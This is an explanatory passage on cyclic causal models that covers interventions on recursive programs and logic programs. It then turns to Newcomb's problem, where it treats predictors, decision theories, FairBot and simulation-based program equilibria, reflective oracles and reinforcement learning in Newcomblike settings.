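- *Copying pair*: f returns g(), and g returns f().
- *Contrary pair*: f returns the opposite of g(), and g returns f().
- *Countdown pair*: f(n) returns 1 if n = 0 and g(n − 1) otherwise, while g(n) returns 0 if n = 0 and f(n − 1) otherwise.

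If we read these definitions as equations between 0s and 1s, the copying pair has two solutions, the contrary pair has none, and the countdown pair has one. In that solution, f(n) is 1 for even n and 0 for odd n, and g(n) is the reverse.

Running the programs gives different results. In the copying pair, f() calls g(), which calls f() again, and so on until the machine runs out of memory. The contrary pair fails in the same way. Both fail before the machine has to choose between two solutions or reaches a contradiction. Only the countdown pair halts. For example, f(3) calls g(2), which calls f(1), which calls g(0), which returns 0, and the other calls pass this 0 back.

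A program may never halt even if its equations have a unique solution. Suppose f returns 0.5 × g() + 1 and g returns 0.5 × f(). These are the equations of the numerical model in the first section, and their only solution is 4/3 for f and 2/3 for g. But calling either function starts an endless chain of calls, because each needs the other's result before it can return. We could approach the solution by guessing two numbers and repeatedly updating them, but a function call doesn't start from a guess.

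### Adding the value "undefined"

Computer scientists deal with this by adding a value, "undefined", for a call that never returns. If a function needs the result of an undefined call, its own result is undefined too, so the opposite of undefined is undefined. The copying pair now has three solutions: both 0, both 1 and both undefined. The contrary pair has one, in which both are undefined.

To choose between solutions, we can use *domain theory*, which Dana Scott began to develop in the late 1960s. It ranks undefined below 0 and below 1, because it contains less information, and ranks neither 0 nor 1 above the other. The *least fixed point* is the solution that ranks below all the others. Pitts (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics*, constructs it by starting with everything undefined and applying the definitions again and again. For the countdown pair, this gives:

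| Round | f(0) | g(0) | f(1) | g(1) | f(2) | g(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every value is eventually defined. In the copying and contrary pairs, each round leaves both functions undefined. The least fixed point matches what the machine does because it contains exactly the results that follow in a finite number of steps.

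The method also works for loops inside a program. Pitts describes a loop that, while X is above 0, multiplies Y by X and then subtracts 1 from X. After n rounds of the method, we know what the loop does for every starting value of X below n. In the limit, we find that the loop multiplies Y by the factorial of X's starting value. If a loop runs forever without doing anything, any result would satisfy its equation, but the least fixed point is no result.

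A least solution always exists because computable functions are *monotone*, meaning that more information about the input never removes any of the output. A function f would recreate the contradiction if it returned 1 when g() never returns and ran forever when g() does, while g returned f(). But f would have to recognise that a call will never return, which Alan Turing proved no program can do in general.

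### Replacing a function

The programming counterpart of do(G=1) is to replace g with a function that always returns 1. This breaks the loop in every pair.

| Program | Solutions | When we run f | After replacing g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying pair | two | never halts | returns 1 |
| Contrary pair | none | never halts | returns 0 |
| f returns 0.5 × g() + 1, g returns 0.5 × f() | one | never halts | returns 1.5 |
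| Countdown pair | one | halts | returns 1 for every n |

The last column matches what the equations predict, so they can give the correct result of an intervention even if the original program never halts.

### Holding a variable fixed while a program runs

Many programs also store values in variables and overwrite them during the run. Icard defines an intervention on such a program as setting a variable at the start and holding it at that value until the run ends. The intervention adds a check before every instruction, and if the instruction would overwrite the variable, the program moves on without changing it.

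Ibeling and Icard (2018) work out the logic of these interventions in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*. Their main example is the program about neighbours from the first section. Alf may be in trouble (A), and Bea and Cam would each like to help (B and C), but not if the other is already helping. Each looks once, forms an intention to help (D for Bea, E for Cam), and then goes to help without looking again. All variables start at 0.

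| Instruction | We hold A at 1 | We hold A and B at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1 | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| If A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1 | E becomes 1 | E stays 0 |
| Set B to D | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
| Set C to E | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

If Alf were in trouble, both neighbours would help. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping, Cam would stay at home.

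This breaks composition, the rule that forcing a variable to the value it would have taken anyway doesn't change the other variables. B ends at 1 in both runs, but in the ordinary run it is still 0 when Cam reads it. The intervention changes that earlier value too.

Structural equations for the same program give yet another prediction. If we fix all the variables except one and see how the program sets that one, we get D = A(1 − C), E = A(1 − B), B = D and C = E. For A = 1, these reduce to B = 1 − C, so exactly one neighbour helps. The program's actual result, in which both help, isn't a solution to these equations.

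One could object that B stands both for whether Bea is helping when Cam looks and for whether she helps in the end. Composition holds again if we give these separate variables. Ibeling and Icard accept this, but think it is too strict to require every model to specify times. They add that we often can't see inside a program. If we ask an image generator for a city, it might produce a blue sky with clouds, but if we ask for a city with a blue sky, it might leave out the clouds. The objection explains why composition fails for Alf's neighbours, but it is less helpful to someone who can only set a program's inputs and look at its outputs.

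### Programs that detect interventions

Composition can also fail because a program can test whether an intervention is holding one of its variables fixed. It copies the variable, tries to flip it, and compares the result with the copy. If the two match, the variable is being held. The program can then look up what to do in a list, which can assign any outcome to any intervention as long as the held variables keep their values.

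The logic of programs in general is therefore very weak. For deterministic programs that always halt, Ibeling and Icard's complete set of axioms amounts to ordinary logic, effectiveness (a held variable has the value we gave it), and the requirement that each intervention has exactly one outcome. Composition and reversibility don't follow from these axioms. Peters and Halpern's models without equations, from the fourth section, are similarly permissive. According to Ibeling and Icard, Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors had already found in 1991 that some standard rules fail for neural networks when someone clamps a node.

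No general procedure can determine what an intervention on a program will do. Suppose a program performs some calculation and then sets X to 1. To know whether X would be 1 if we held Y at 1, we have to know whether the calculation ever ends, which is Turing's halting problem. No general procedure can determine the arrows in a program's causal graph either. Icard shows that if one variable directly affects another, a systematic search will eventually find two interventions that reveal the effect. If there is no direct effect, the search may go on forever.

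It is much easier to decide whether *some* program makes a given counterfactual statement true. This problem is NP-complete, like satisfiability in propositional logic, because it is enough to consider small programs that look up their outcomes in a list.

### Programs that behave like equations

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* identifies a class of programs that obey the usual rules. They must produce a result under every computable intervention, and they must also meet three conditions:

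1. The program writes each variable only once.
2. If we hold further variables at the values they would have had anyway, nothing changes.
3. We can assign a time to each variable so that variables influence only later ones.

Every such program has an acyclic SCM with computable equations that gives the same results under all computable interventions, and vice versa. To turn the equations into a program, we write a routine for each variable, which calls the routines for any earlier variables it needs. To find a program's equation for X, we hold all the other variables fixed and see what the program writes to X.

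The second condition is composition itself, so the theorem doesn't explain why a program would obey it. But we can't drop the condition. Suppose a program checks whether B is still blank, sets C to 1 if it is and to 0 if it isn't, and then sets B to 1. Left alone, the program ends with B = C = 1. If we hold B at 1 from the start, C is 0. The program writes each variable only once, and B doesn't count as influencing C, because C is 0 whichever value we hold B at. So this program meets the other two conditions and still violates composition.

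The same approach works for programs that use randomness. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) treats them as ordinary programs that read a sequence of coin flips, which play the role of noise in an SCM. The probability of a counterfactual is the total probability of the sequences for which it is true. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) shows that a restricted class of these programs is equivalent to acyclic SCMs with computable equations, including in the probabilities they assign to counterfactuals.

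### Treating each call as a separate event

The loop in the countdown pair disappears if we give each call its own variable. For f(3), the equations F3 = G2, G2 = F1, F1 = G0 and G0 = 0 form a chain. If a function calls itself more than once, the calls form a tree. The Fibonacci function returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1, and fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2) for larger numbers. So fib(4) calls fib(3) and fib(2), and fib(3) makes its own call to fib(2). Since every call follows the same code, the graph repeats a single pattern. The full graph may be infinite, but a run that halts uses only a finite part of it.

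Icard gives the example of a program that simulates a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts at 1 and moves forward by 1 in each round. The hare starts at 0 and has a 1/4 chance in each round of jumping forward by between 1 and 7, with each distance equally likely. The program repeats these steps until the hare catches up. If each animal's position in each round is a separate variable, the program's graph is two chains with no loop.

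Suppose the hare jumps 1 in the first round, stays put in the second, and jumps 3 in the third, which brings it level with the tortoise at 4. If it hadn't jumped in the first round, the same coin flips would have taken it only to 3. It would then catch the tortoise at 5 in the next round only if it jumped at least 2, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

We can also unroll the contrary pair into F1 = 1 − G1, G1 = F2, F2 = 1 − G2, and so on forever. This removes the contradiction, because different calls to f can now have different values. There are two solutions, in which successive calls to f have the values 1, 0, 1, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The unrolled copying pair also has two solutions, like the infinite chain in the fourth section. But neither program halts, because every call must make another call before it can return a value.

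### Changing one call or every call

When calls are separate events, "what if g returned 1?" has several meanings. In the contrary pair, they lead to different results:

| Change | What f() returns |
|---|---|
| Only the first call to g returns 1 | 0 |
| Only the second call to g returns 1 | 1 |
| Every call to g returns 1 | 0 |

If only the second call to g returns 1, the second call to f returns 0. The first call to g passes on this 0, so the first call to f returns 1.

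The cyclic model F = 1 − G, G = F can represent only the change to every call. It has a single variable for g, so it can't describe a run in which one call to g returns 0 and another returns 1. This distinction also matters in the next section, where a predictor may run a copy of an agent's program.

The number of separate changes we can make depends on how the program runs. A simple recursive program calls fib(2) twice when it computes fib(4), which is normally 3. If one of those calls returns 10 instead of 1, the result is 12, and if both do, it is 21. Many programs instead store results to avoid repeating work, so they compute fib(2) once and use the result twice. Changing that result to 10 gives 21. Both versions compute the same function, but only the version without storage lets us change one use of fib(2) without changing the other.

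### Rules that support each other

A logic program is a list of rules, such as "p if q", from which a computer works out which facts follow. Suppose two neighbouring houses each catch fire if the other is burning. If p and q stand for the two fires, the rules are "p if q" and "q if p".

As equations, these rules allow both houses to burn even though nothing started the fire. Logic programmers usually count a fact as true only if the rules derive it from facts already established, so here both p and q are false. (A standard Prolog interpreter, which works backwards from a question, would run forever on these rules, like the copying pair.)

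This reading gives sensible answers about interventions. If we set fire to either house, both burn, and if we do nothing, neither burns. No structural equations for the two houses alone can give all of these answers, because together the answers violate reversibility. The couple in the fourth section fit the same pattern, since both stay at home though each would go out if the other did.

Not everyone who reads rules causally agrees about circular support. *CP-logic (2009)* presents a language in which rules describe a process that makes facts true step by step, so the rule "Q if Q" leaves Q false. In the causal theories of Norman McCain and Hudson Turner, by contrast, there must be a cause for Q or a cause for its absence. If Q is true, the rule provides a cause, but nothing could cause Q to be false, so Q has to be true. We now have four interpretations of the same rule:

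| Interpretation of "Q if Q" | Result |
|---|---|
| Structural equation, Q = Q | true or false |
| Function that returns its own result | never halts |
| CP-logic | false |
| McCain and Turner's causal theories | true |

Rules that contain "not" need a more careful definition, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz provided. We guess which facts are true and delete every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts. We then drop the "not" conditions from the remaining rules and derive all the facts we can, starting with none assumed true. If the derived facts are exactly the ones we guessed, the guess is a *stable model*.

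The rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" have two stable models. If we guess that only p is true, we delete "q if not p", and "p if not q" becomes "p". We then derive only p, which matches the guess, so p alone is a stable model. By the same reasoning, q alone is also a stable model. The other two guesses fail because we derive both p and q if we guess that neither is true, and we derive neither if we guess that both are true.

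These rules also describe Alf's neighbours when Alf is in trouble, if p means "Bea helps" and q means "Cam helps". The stable models are the same as the solutions of the structural equations, and in each of them exactly one neighbour helps. In Icard's program, both help. The contrary pair, written as "p if not q" and "q if p", has no stable model.

*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge (2025)* justifies this definition in causal terms. It translates logic programs into a formal theory of causal explanation and proves that their stable models are exactly the worlds that are "causally founded" in that theory. In *Logic Programming Semantics for Causal Processes*, Weitkämper (2026) adds time by asking which states a causal process can eventually reach and how these relate to the different readings of a logic program. On this view, cyclic rules are short descriptions of possible feedback loops.

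We intervene on a logic program by deleting the rules for a fact and inserting the value we want. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) uses this operation in ProbLog, a logic programming language with random facts, and proves that it can reproduce the counterfactual probabilities of an SCM. The proof assumes that for each setting of the random facts, the rules have exactly one *supported model*, which is a solution of the corresponding equations. Programs without loops always meet this condition, but the burning houses example doesn't, because its equations allow both houses to burn or neither.

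### When is a cyclic summary of a program faithful?

Suppose that a program's functions only return values and never overwrite shared variables, and that every function halts. Then the least fixed point has no undefined values. Any solution must agree with it wherever it is defined, so the equations have only one solution. If the program also halts whichever functions we replace with constants, a cyclic SCM with one variable per function correctly predicts the result of every such replacement.

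Programs that call each other can contain real loops. Suppose f returns 0 if a switch is on and g() if it is off, while g returns f() if the switch is on and 1 if it is off. Each function depends on the other, but never for the same position of the switch, so every run halts. The SCM for F and G has arrows in both directions, and it correctly predicts the result of replacing either function.

When a program overwrites variables, holding one at its final value can change the rest of the run even if the program halts, as Alf's neighbours show. This doesn't happen in programs that give each variable its final value before any instruction reads it.

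A program can also search for the solution of a loop by updating the values repeatedly, as many spreadsheets do if the user allows circular references. As with the unrolled loop in the fifth section, the cyclic model then describes only lasting interventions, in which we hold a cell fixed in every round.

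## Should an agent and a predictor that model each other be treated as a cyclic model?

In a puzzle William Newcomb devised in 1960, you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99 percent of earlier cases.

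| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Newcomb said he would take one box. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), found that people split almost evenly and that many on each side think the other side is just being silly.

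The prediction depends in some way on the agent's choice. If the choice also depends on the prediction, because the agent can see it or work it out, a model of the two may need a loop.

### When the agent can see the prediction

Let A be 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if the agent takes both. Let P be 1 if the predictor expects one box and 0 otherwise. If the predictor is always right, P = A. In the original puzzle the agent can't see P, so A doesn't depend on it, and there is exactly one solution for each agent.

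In *transparent Newcomb*, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The agent's policy can now be any of four rules. If we keep the equation P = A, two of these rules cause trouble:

| Agent's policy | Solutions of P = A | Outcome if the predictor considers only a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | one | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | one | $1,000 |
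| Copy: one box if the million is there, otherwise both | two | $1,000,000 |
| Defy: both boxes if the million is there, otherwise one | none | $0 |

The copying agent has the equation A = P, so the predictor is right whether or not the million is there. The defying agent has the equation A = 1 − P, which makes every prediction wrong, as in the grandfather paradox.

The last column shows how MacDermott and colleagues avoid both problems. Their predictor fills the box if the agent would take one box *upon seeing the million*. The prediction depends on the agent's policy for that situation, not on what the agent actually does. A defying agent would take both boxes if the million were there, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the agent never saw the million. The arrows run from the policy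 to the prediction and from both to the action, so there is no loop.

### What changes if we force the choice?

We can compare models of the original puzzle by asking what do(A=1) does to the prediction. Suppose an agent is disposed to take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Someone then intervenes to set A=1 by grabbing the agent's arm and making them take only the opaque box. The box is still empty, so a model with an arrow from A to P gives the wrong result, because in that model do(A=1) puts a million dollars in the box.

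Modeling the agent and predictor with a common cause, rather than a cycle, gives the right answer. The agent's disposition, or policy, affects both the action and the prediction, so forcing the action doesn't change the prediction, while changing the policy changes both. MacDermott and colleagues draw the graph this way, with a separate variable for the policy, as in structural causal games.

They use such graphs to distinguish three theories of how to choose. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best results under do(A=a). *Evidential decision theory* treats the agent's own action as an observation, so it recommends the action with the best results conditional on A=a. *Functional decision theory* recommends the policy with the best results under an intervention on the policy.

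| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

Evidential decision theory recommends a different choice when the boxes are transparent, because an agent who can see the money learns nothing more about it by choosing.

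In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In the twin version, both players run the same program. MacDermott and colleagues point out that "changing your policy" could then mean changing what the program does on your machine, which has no effect on your twin, or changing what it does everywhere, which changes your twin's policy too. They call the second kind of causation *logical*. In a footnote, they mention that each twin's policy could cause the other's, which would make a loop, but they model the situation from one agent's point of view.

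### Spohn's shadow arrow

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended taking both boxes for decades before changing his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, and uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka to explain why. In the puzzle, a scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, but you keep the money whether or not you drink it.

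If you leave the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink, and the scanner will have found no intention. But if you make a firm decision before midnight to drink, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. This gives the better result, since $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

If we leave the decision out of this graph, the drinking seems to affect the earlier reading. Spohn calls this apparent link a "shadow arrow", which represents the missing common cause, not backward causation. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision affects both the prediction and the action, so a graph without the decision has a shadow arrow from the action to the prediction.

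The shadow arrow gives the right answer when the agent changes the action by deciding differently, but not when someone else changes it by grabbing the agent's arm. The usual two-headed arrow for a hidden common cause would be clearer, because readers wouldn't mistake it for an effect of the action.

Spohn's account also requires the decision to come before the prediction. This fits the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision, but you may hear about Newcomb's boxes only when you are standing in front of them. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to one box all along, just as you have long had a belief about whether polar bears live in Africa without ever thinking about it. He admits this may be the weak part of the account. It is at least plausible for a computer program, whose response to the boxes may follow from code that somebody wrote years earlier.

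An earlier paper, *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn, 2003), applies the same idea to two players. It defines a *dependency equilibrium*, in which each player does what is best given what their own action indicates about the other player's. Mutual cooperation is one such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Each action seems to cause the other, which Spohn considers impossible. He again explains this by a common cause that the simple model leaves out.

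### An abstract version of the action

*Saving Time* (Garrabrant, 2021) aims to remove such loops by distinguishing levels of detail. It suggests that an abstract model of the action comes causally before the predictor fills the boxes, while the physical action comes after. If we read this as a causal graph, forcing the physical action leaves the prediction unchanged, as it would if the two only shared a common cause.

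Garrabrant is less comfortable with the case of two programs that each cooperate because they can prove the other will. One could say that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before both programs run. But Garrabrant also wants to say that each program's cooperation causes the other's, and calls this loop an important part of the structure.

Garrabrant hopes this proposal will work, but it is not yet a theory. An abstract variable is normally a function of a more detailed one, so an ordinary causal graph would have an arrow from the detailed action to its abstract version. Garrabrant needs the arrow to point the other way. One could put the abstract version first and add a copy after the detailed action, but then nothing in the graph determines which copy is which.

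*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (Poellinger 2013), a reply to Spohn, keeps the link between the action A and the prediction P but doesn't treat it as causal. A reader's comment on Garrabrant's post describes the link as undirected, so do(A) doesn't cut it, and setting A to 1 changes P to 1. This would be wrong for the agent whose arm someone grabs, so A has to mean the choice the agent's reasoning leads to, not the movement of the agent's hand.

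### Does the prediction depend on the action at all?

One argument against a loop is that a predictor can't use an action that hasn't happened yet. The prediction depends on a *model* of the action, which may be wrong. Another reader of Garrabrant's post makes the same point about planning, arguing that if agents responded to the actual future, nobody would lose money on the stock market.

One reply is that the predictor may run the agent's own program. The action and the prediction are then two results of the same computation, and they will match unless one of the machines malfunctions. Changing only the run that produces the action would leave the prediction unchanged, but changing what the program itself returns would change both.

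This reply is correct, but it supports a model with a common cause. If F is what the program returns, then A = F and P = F, and do(F=1) changes both. There is a loop only if F also depends on P. In the original puzzle it doesn't, so the model isn't cyclic, however good the predictor is. A loop appears when the agent sees the prediction or works it out, and the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice.

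It is also unclear what it means to intervene on F. If a program returns 0, the claim that it returns 1 is mathematically false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory, don't explain how to calculate what would follow if such a claim were true. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Such agents could exist, so the supposition isn't contradictory, and it fits an intervention on the policy variable.

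### Are the two sides playing different games?

Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because it mixes two games. They name the players Fearful and Realist:

- Fearful thinks that the predictor fixes the chance of each prediction *given each choice*, and that the agent then sets the chance of each choice. With a reliable predictor, it is best to take one box.
- Realist thinks that the predictor fixes the chance of each prediction, and that the agent sets the chance of each choice independently of it. It is then best to take both boxes.

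Wolpert and Benford prove that the agent's choice can't be independent of the prediction if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time both with people who take one box and with people who take both. If the choice is independent, the predictor's success rate with people who take one box is just the chance that it predicts one box, and its success rate with people who take both is the chance that it predicts both. These add up to 1, so they can't both be 99 percent. The only exception is an agent who always makes the same choice, because one of the success rates is then undefined.

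According to Wolpert and Benford, the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant because the conflict arises for any success rate above one half. They are right about the conflict, but accuracy does slightly affect the advice. Fearful should take one box only if the success rate is above 50.05 percent, since otherwise the extra $1,000 is worth more.

Wolpert and Benford also say that their solution doesn't need the concept of causality, which is harder to accept. Suppose an agent always takes one box and the predictor is always right. Then A = P = 1 every time, which fits both games. Fearful and Realist agree about everything that happens, but they disagree about an intervention: how much money the agent would have received by taking both boxes. Wolpert and Benford have shown that the story doesn't specify the game, but we have to know how the predictor works to choose between the games.

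### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version in which more computing power makes an agent worse off. Vladimir Slepnev published it as "agent simulates predictor" in a LessWrong forum post, *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The agent can run the predictor's program step by step, while the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms. The agent works out the prediction, treats it as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty.

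The equations have a unique solution. The agent takes both boxes whatever it finds, so A = 0, and P = A gives P = 0. The agent gets $1,000 because its simulation leads it to treat P as fixed, although P depends on how the agent would respond to the simulation.

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem contradicted itself, because the predictor responds to the agent's choice in one half of the story but not in the other. Others complained that the problem didn't specify what happens if the predictor can't reach a conclusion.

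*Agents That Can Predict Their Newcomb Predictor* (2015) addresses both complaints by defining the agent and the predictor as precise programs. The predictor searches for a proof that the agent will take one box or a proof that it will take both, and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds neither. The agent searches for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. If it finds no proof, it takes both boxes.

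One of the two programs uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and can search for proofs without a time limit. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but considers only proofs up to a certain length. ZFC is stronger, and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true.

If the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that the predictor will be right. It therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and it can't prove that any action leads to more, so it takes one box and gets the million.

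If the predictor uses ZFC, the agent gets $1,000. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, the agent could confirm this by following the predictor's limited search to the end. It would then prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and take both. The agent would also take both if the predictor expected it to. The predictor can prove all of this, so it leaves the $1,000,000 out of the box.

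So an agent can do well even though it reasons about its own predictor. In these two cases, the outcome depends on whether the agent can prove that the predictor is right before it knows the prediction. One comment on the post suggests that the second agent may not be making a mistake, because it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

### A small chance of not simulating

If two programs each simulate the other before they act, neither ever finishes, like the copying pair in the previous section. We could instead treat their rules as equations and look for solutions, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that there are often several solutions or none. Each program could avoid the problem by cooperating only with programs whose code is identical to its own. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem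 and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program's code would then make the other defect.

Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to make simulation stop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated opponent's action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe and extend this approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

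When two such programs play each other, one program simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. With ε = 0.01, the chain has 99 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, and all the programs above it copy this, so both players always cooperate.

We can see which solution this selects by writing x and y for the two programs' chances of cooperating:

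- x = ε + (1 − ε)y
- y = ε + (1 − ε)x

If ε is 0, any x = y is a solution. For any ε above 0, the only solution is x = y = 1. If the programs instead defected with probability ε and copied otherwise, the only solution would be x = y = 0. The default action therefore determines the solution, even when ε is very small.

With the payoffs above, a program that always defects against this one gets 1 + 2ε on average, or 1.02 for ε = 0.01, while a program that always cooperates gets 2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is less than 1/2.

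The method can fail with three players. Each program now has two opponents to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is less than 1/2, that average is more than one, and the simulations may multiply forever.

Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help either. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 started it or was responding to a defection by player 3, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

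Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, but removes numbers from the start of the sequence they receive, so their counts are lower. The simulations can't go deeper than the first count, so they always stop.

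The programs in effect simulate a repeated game, starting from their default actions. With shared random numbers, they can reach any payoffs possible in the game that give each player more than the worst the others could force on them. Cooper and colleagues show that programs can still cooperate in the three-player example without shared random numbers, but prove that simulation-based programs then can't reach all the payoffs that programs comparing source code can.

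### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues use proof search instead of simulation. Their program *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself, even though mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible. The theorem says that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S itself. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code implies that if S is provable, then FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. So S is provable, and FairBot cooperates.

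FairBot cooperates with exact copies of itself, with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some versions that use different axioms. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate with anyone, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore also design *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it finds a second proof, from slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

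FairBot cooperates with itself because it looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. By the same argument, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against itself.

We can also pair FairBot with a contrary program, which cooperates only if it can prove that FairBot will defect. FairBot defects if there is no proof that the contrary program cooperates. But to prove that something has no proof, Peano arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that it can't. The contrary program therefore finds no proof and defects. FairBot defects too, even though the contrary program is designed to do the opposite of FairBot. There is no contradiction, because each program responds to what it can prove about the other rather than to what the other does.

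Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so FairBot also works with a long enough limit. Cooper and colleagues raise a more serious practical problem, which is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot argument as an example of programs that choose their actions after reading each other's code.

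### An oracle that can answer at random

The third method lets programs query an oracle about each other. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) describe an oracle that answers questions of the form "does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M can itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

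This last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the rule allows the oracle to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that can handle all such queries at once.

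They then build agents that use the oracle to find out which action has the better expected result according to causal decision theory. When these agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of the game, there is an oracle that makes the agents play it. The method therefore guarantees that a solution exists, but doesn't determine which one the agents play if there are several. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents defect because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

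We can now compare what the three methods do with an agent that copies or defies its prediction. The agent and the predictor each return 1 for one box and 0 for both:

| Method | Agent copies the prediction | Agent defies the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | never halts | never halts |
| Simulation, with a small chance of returning 1 at once | both return 1 | each returns 1 about half the time |
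| Search for a proof that justifies returning 1 | both return 1 | both return 0 |
| Reflective oracle, asking whether the other's chance of returning 1 exceeds 1/2 | both 0, both 1, or both random, depending on the oracle | each returns 1 half the time |

None of these methods makes the defying agent's equations true. With simulation, the agent defies a fresh run of the predictor, which may differ from the run that filled the box. With proofs, the agent doesn't learn the prediction. With the oracle, it learns only about probabilities.

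No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approach the oracle's answers by revising its guesses, although it may never be possible to tell which guess is final. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this to construct players whose strategies come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, even if the players don't know the rules of the game at first.

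### What does a learner converge to?

The agents discussed so far reason about their predictor, but many AI systems instead learn from experience which actions lead to high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), studies what happens when the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as on its actions. In their example, other drivers learn to cut in front of a self-driving car that is always careful, but they don't treat it differently if it brakes carefully on only a few random days.

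In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability p of taking only the opaque box, and puts 10 in that box with probability p and nothing otherwise. The other box contains 5. For any given policy, taking only the opaque box yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 5 more. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take only the opaque box.

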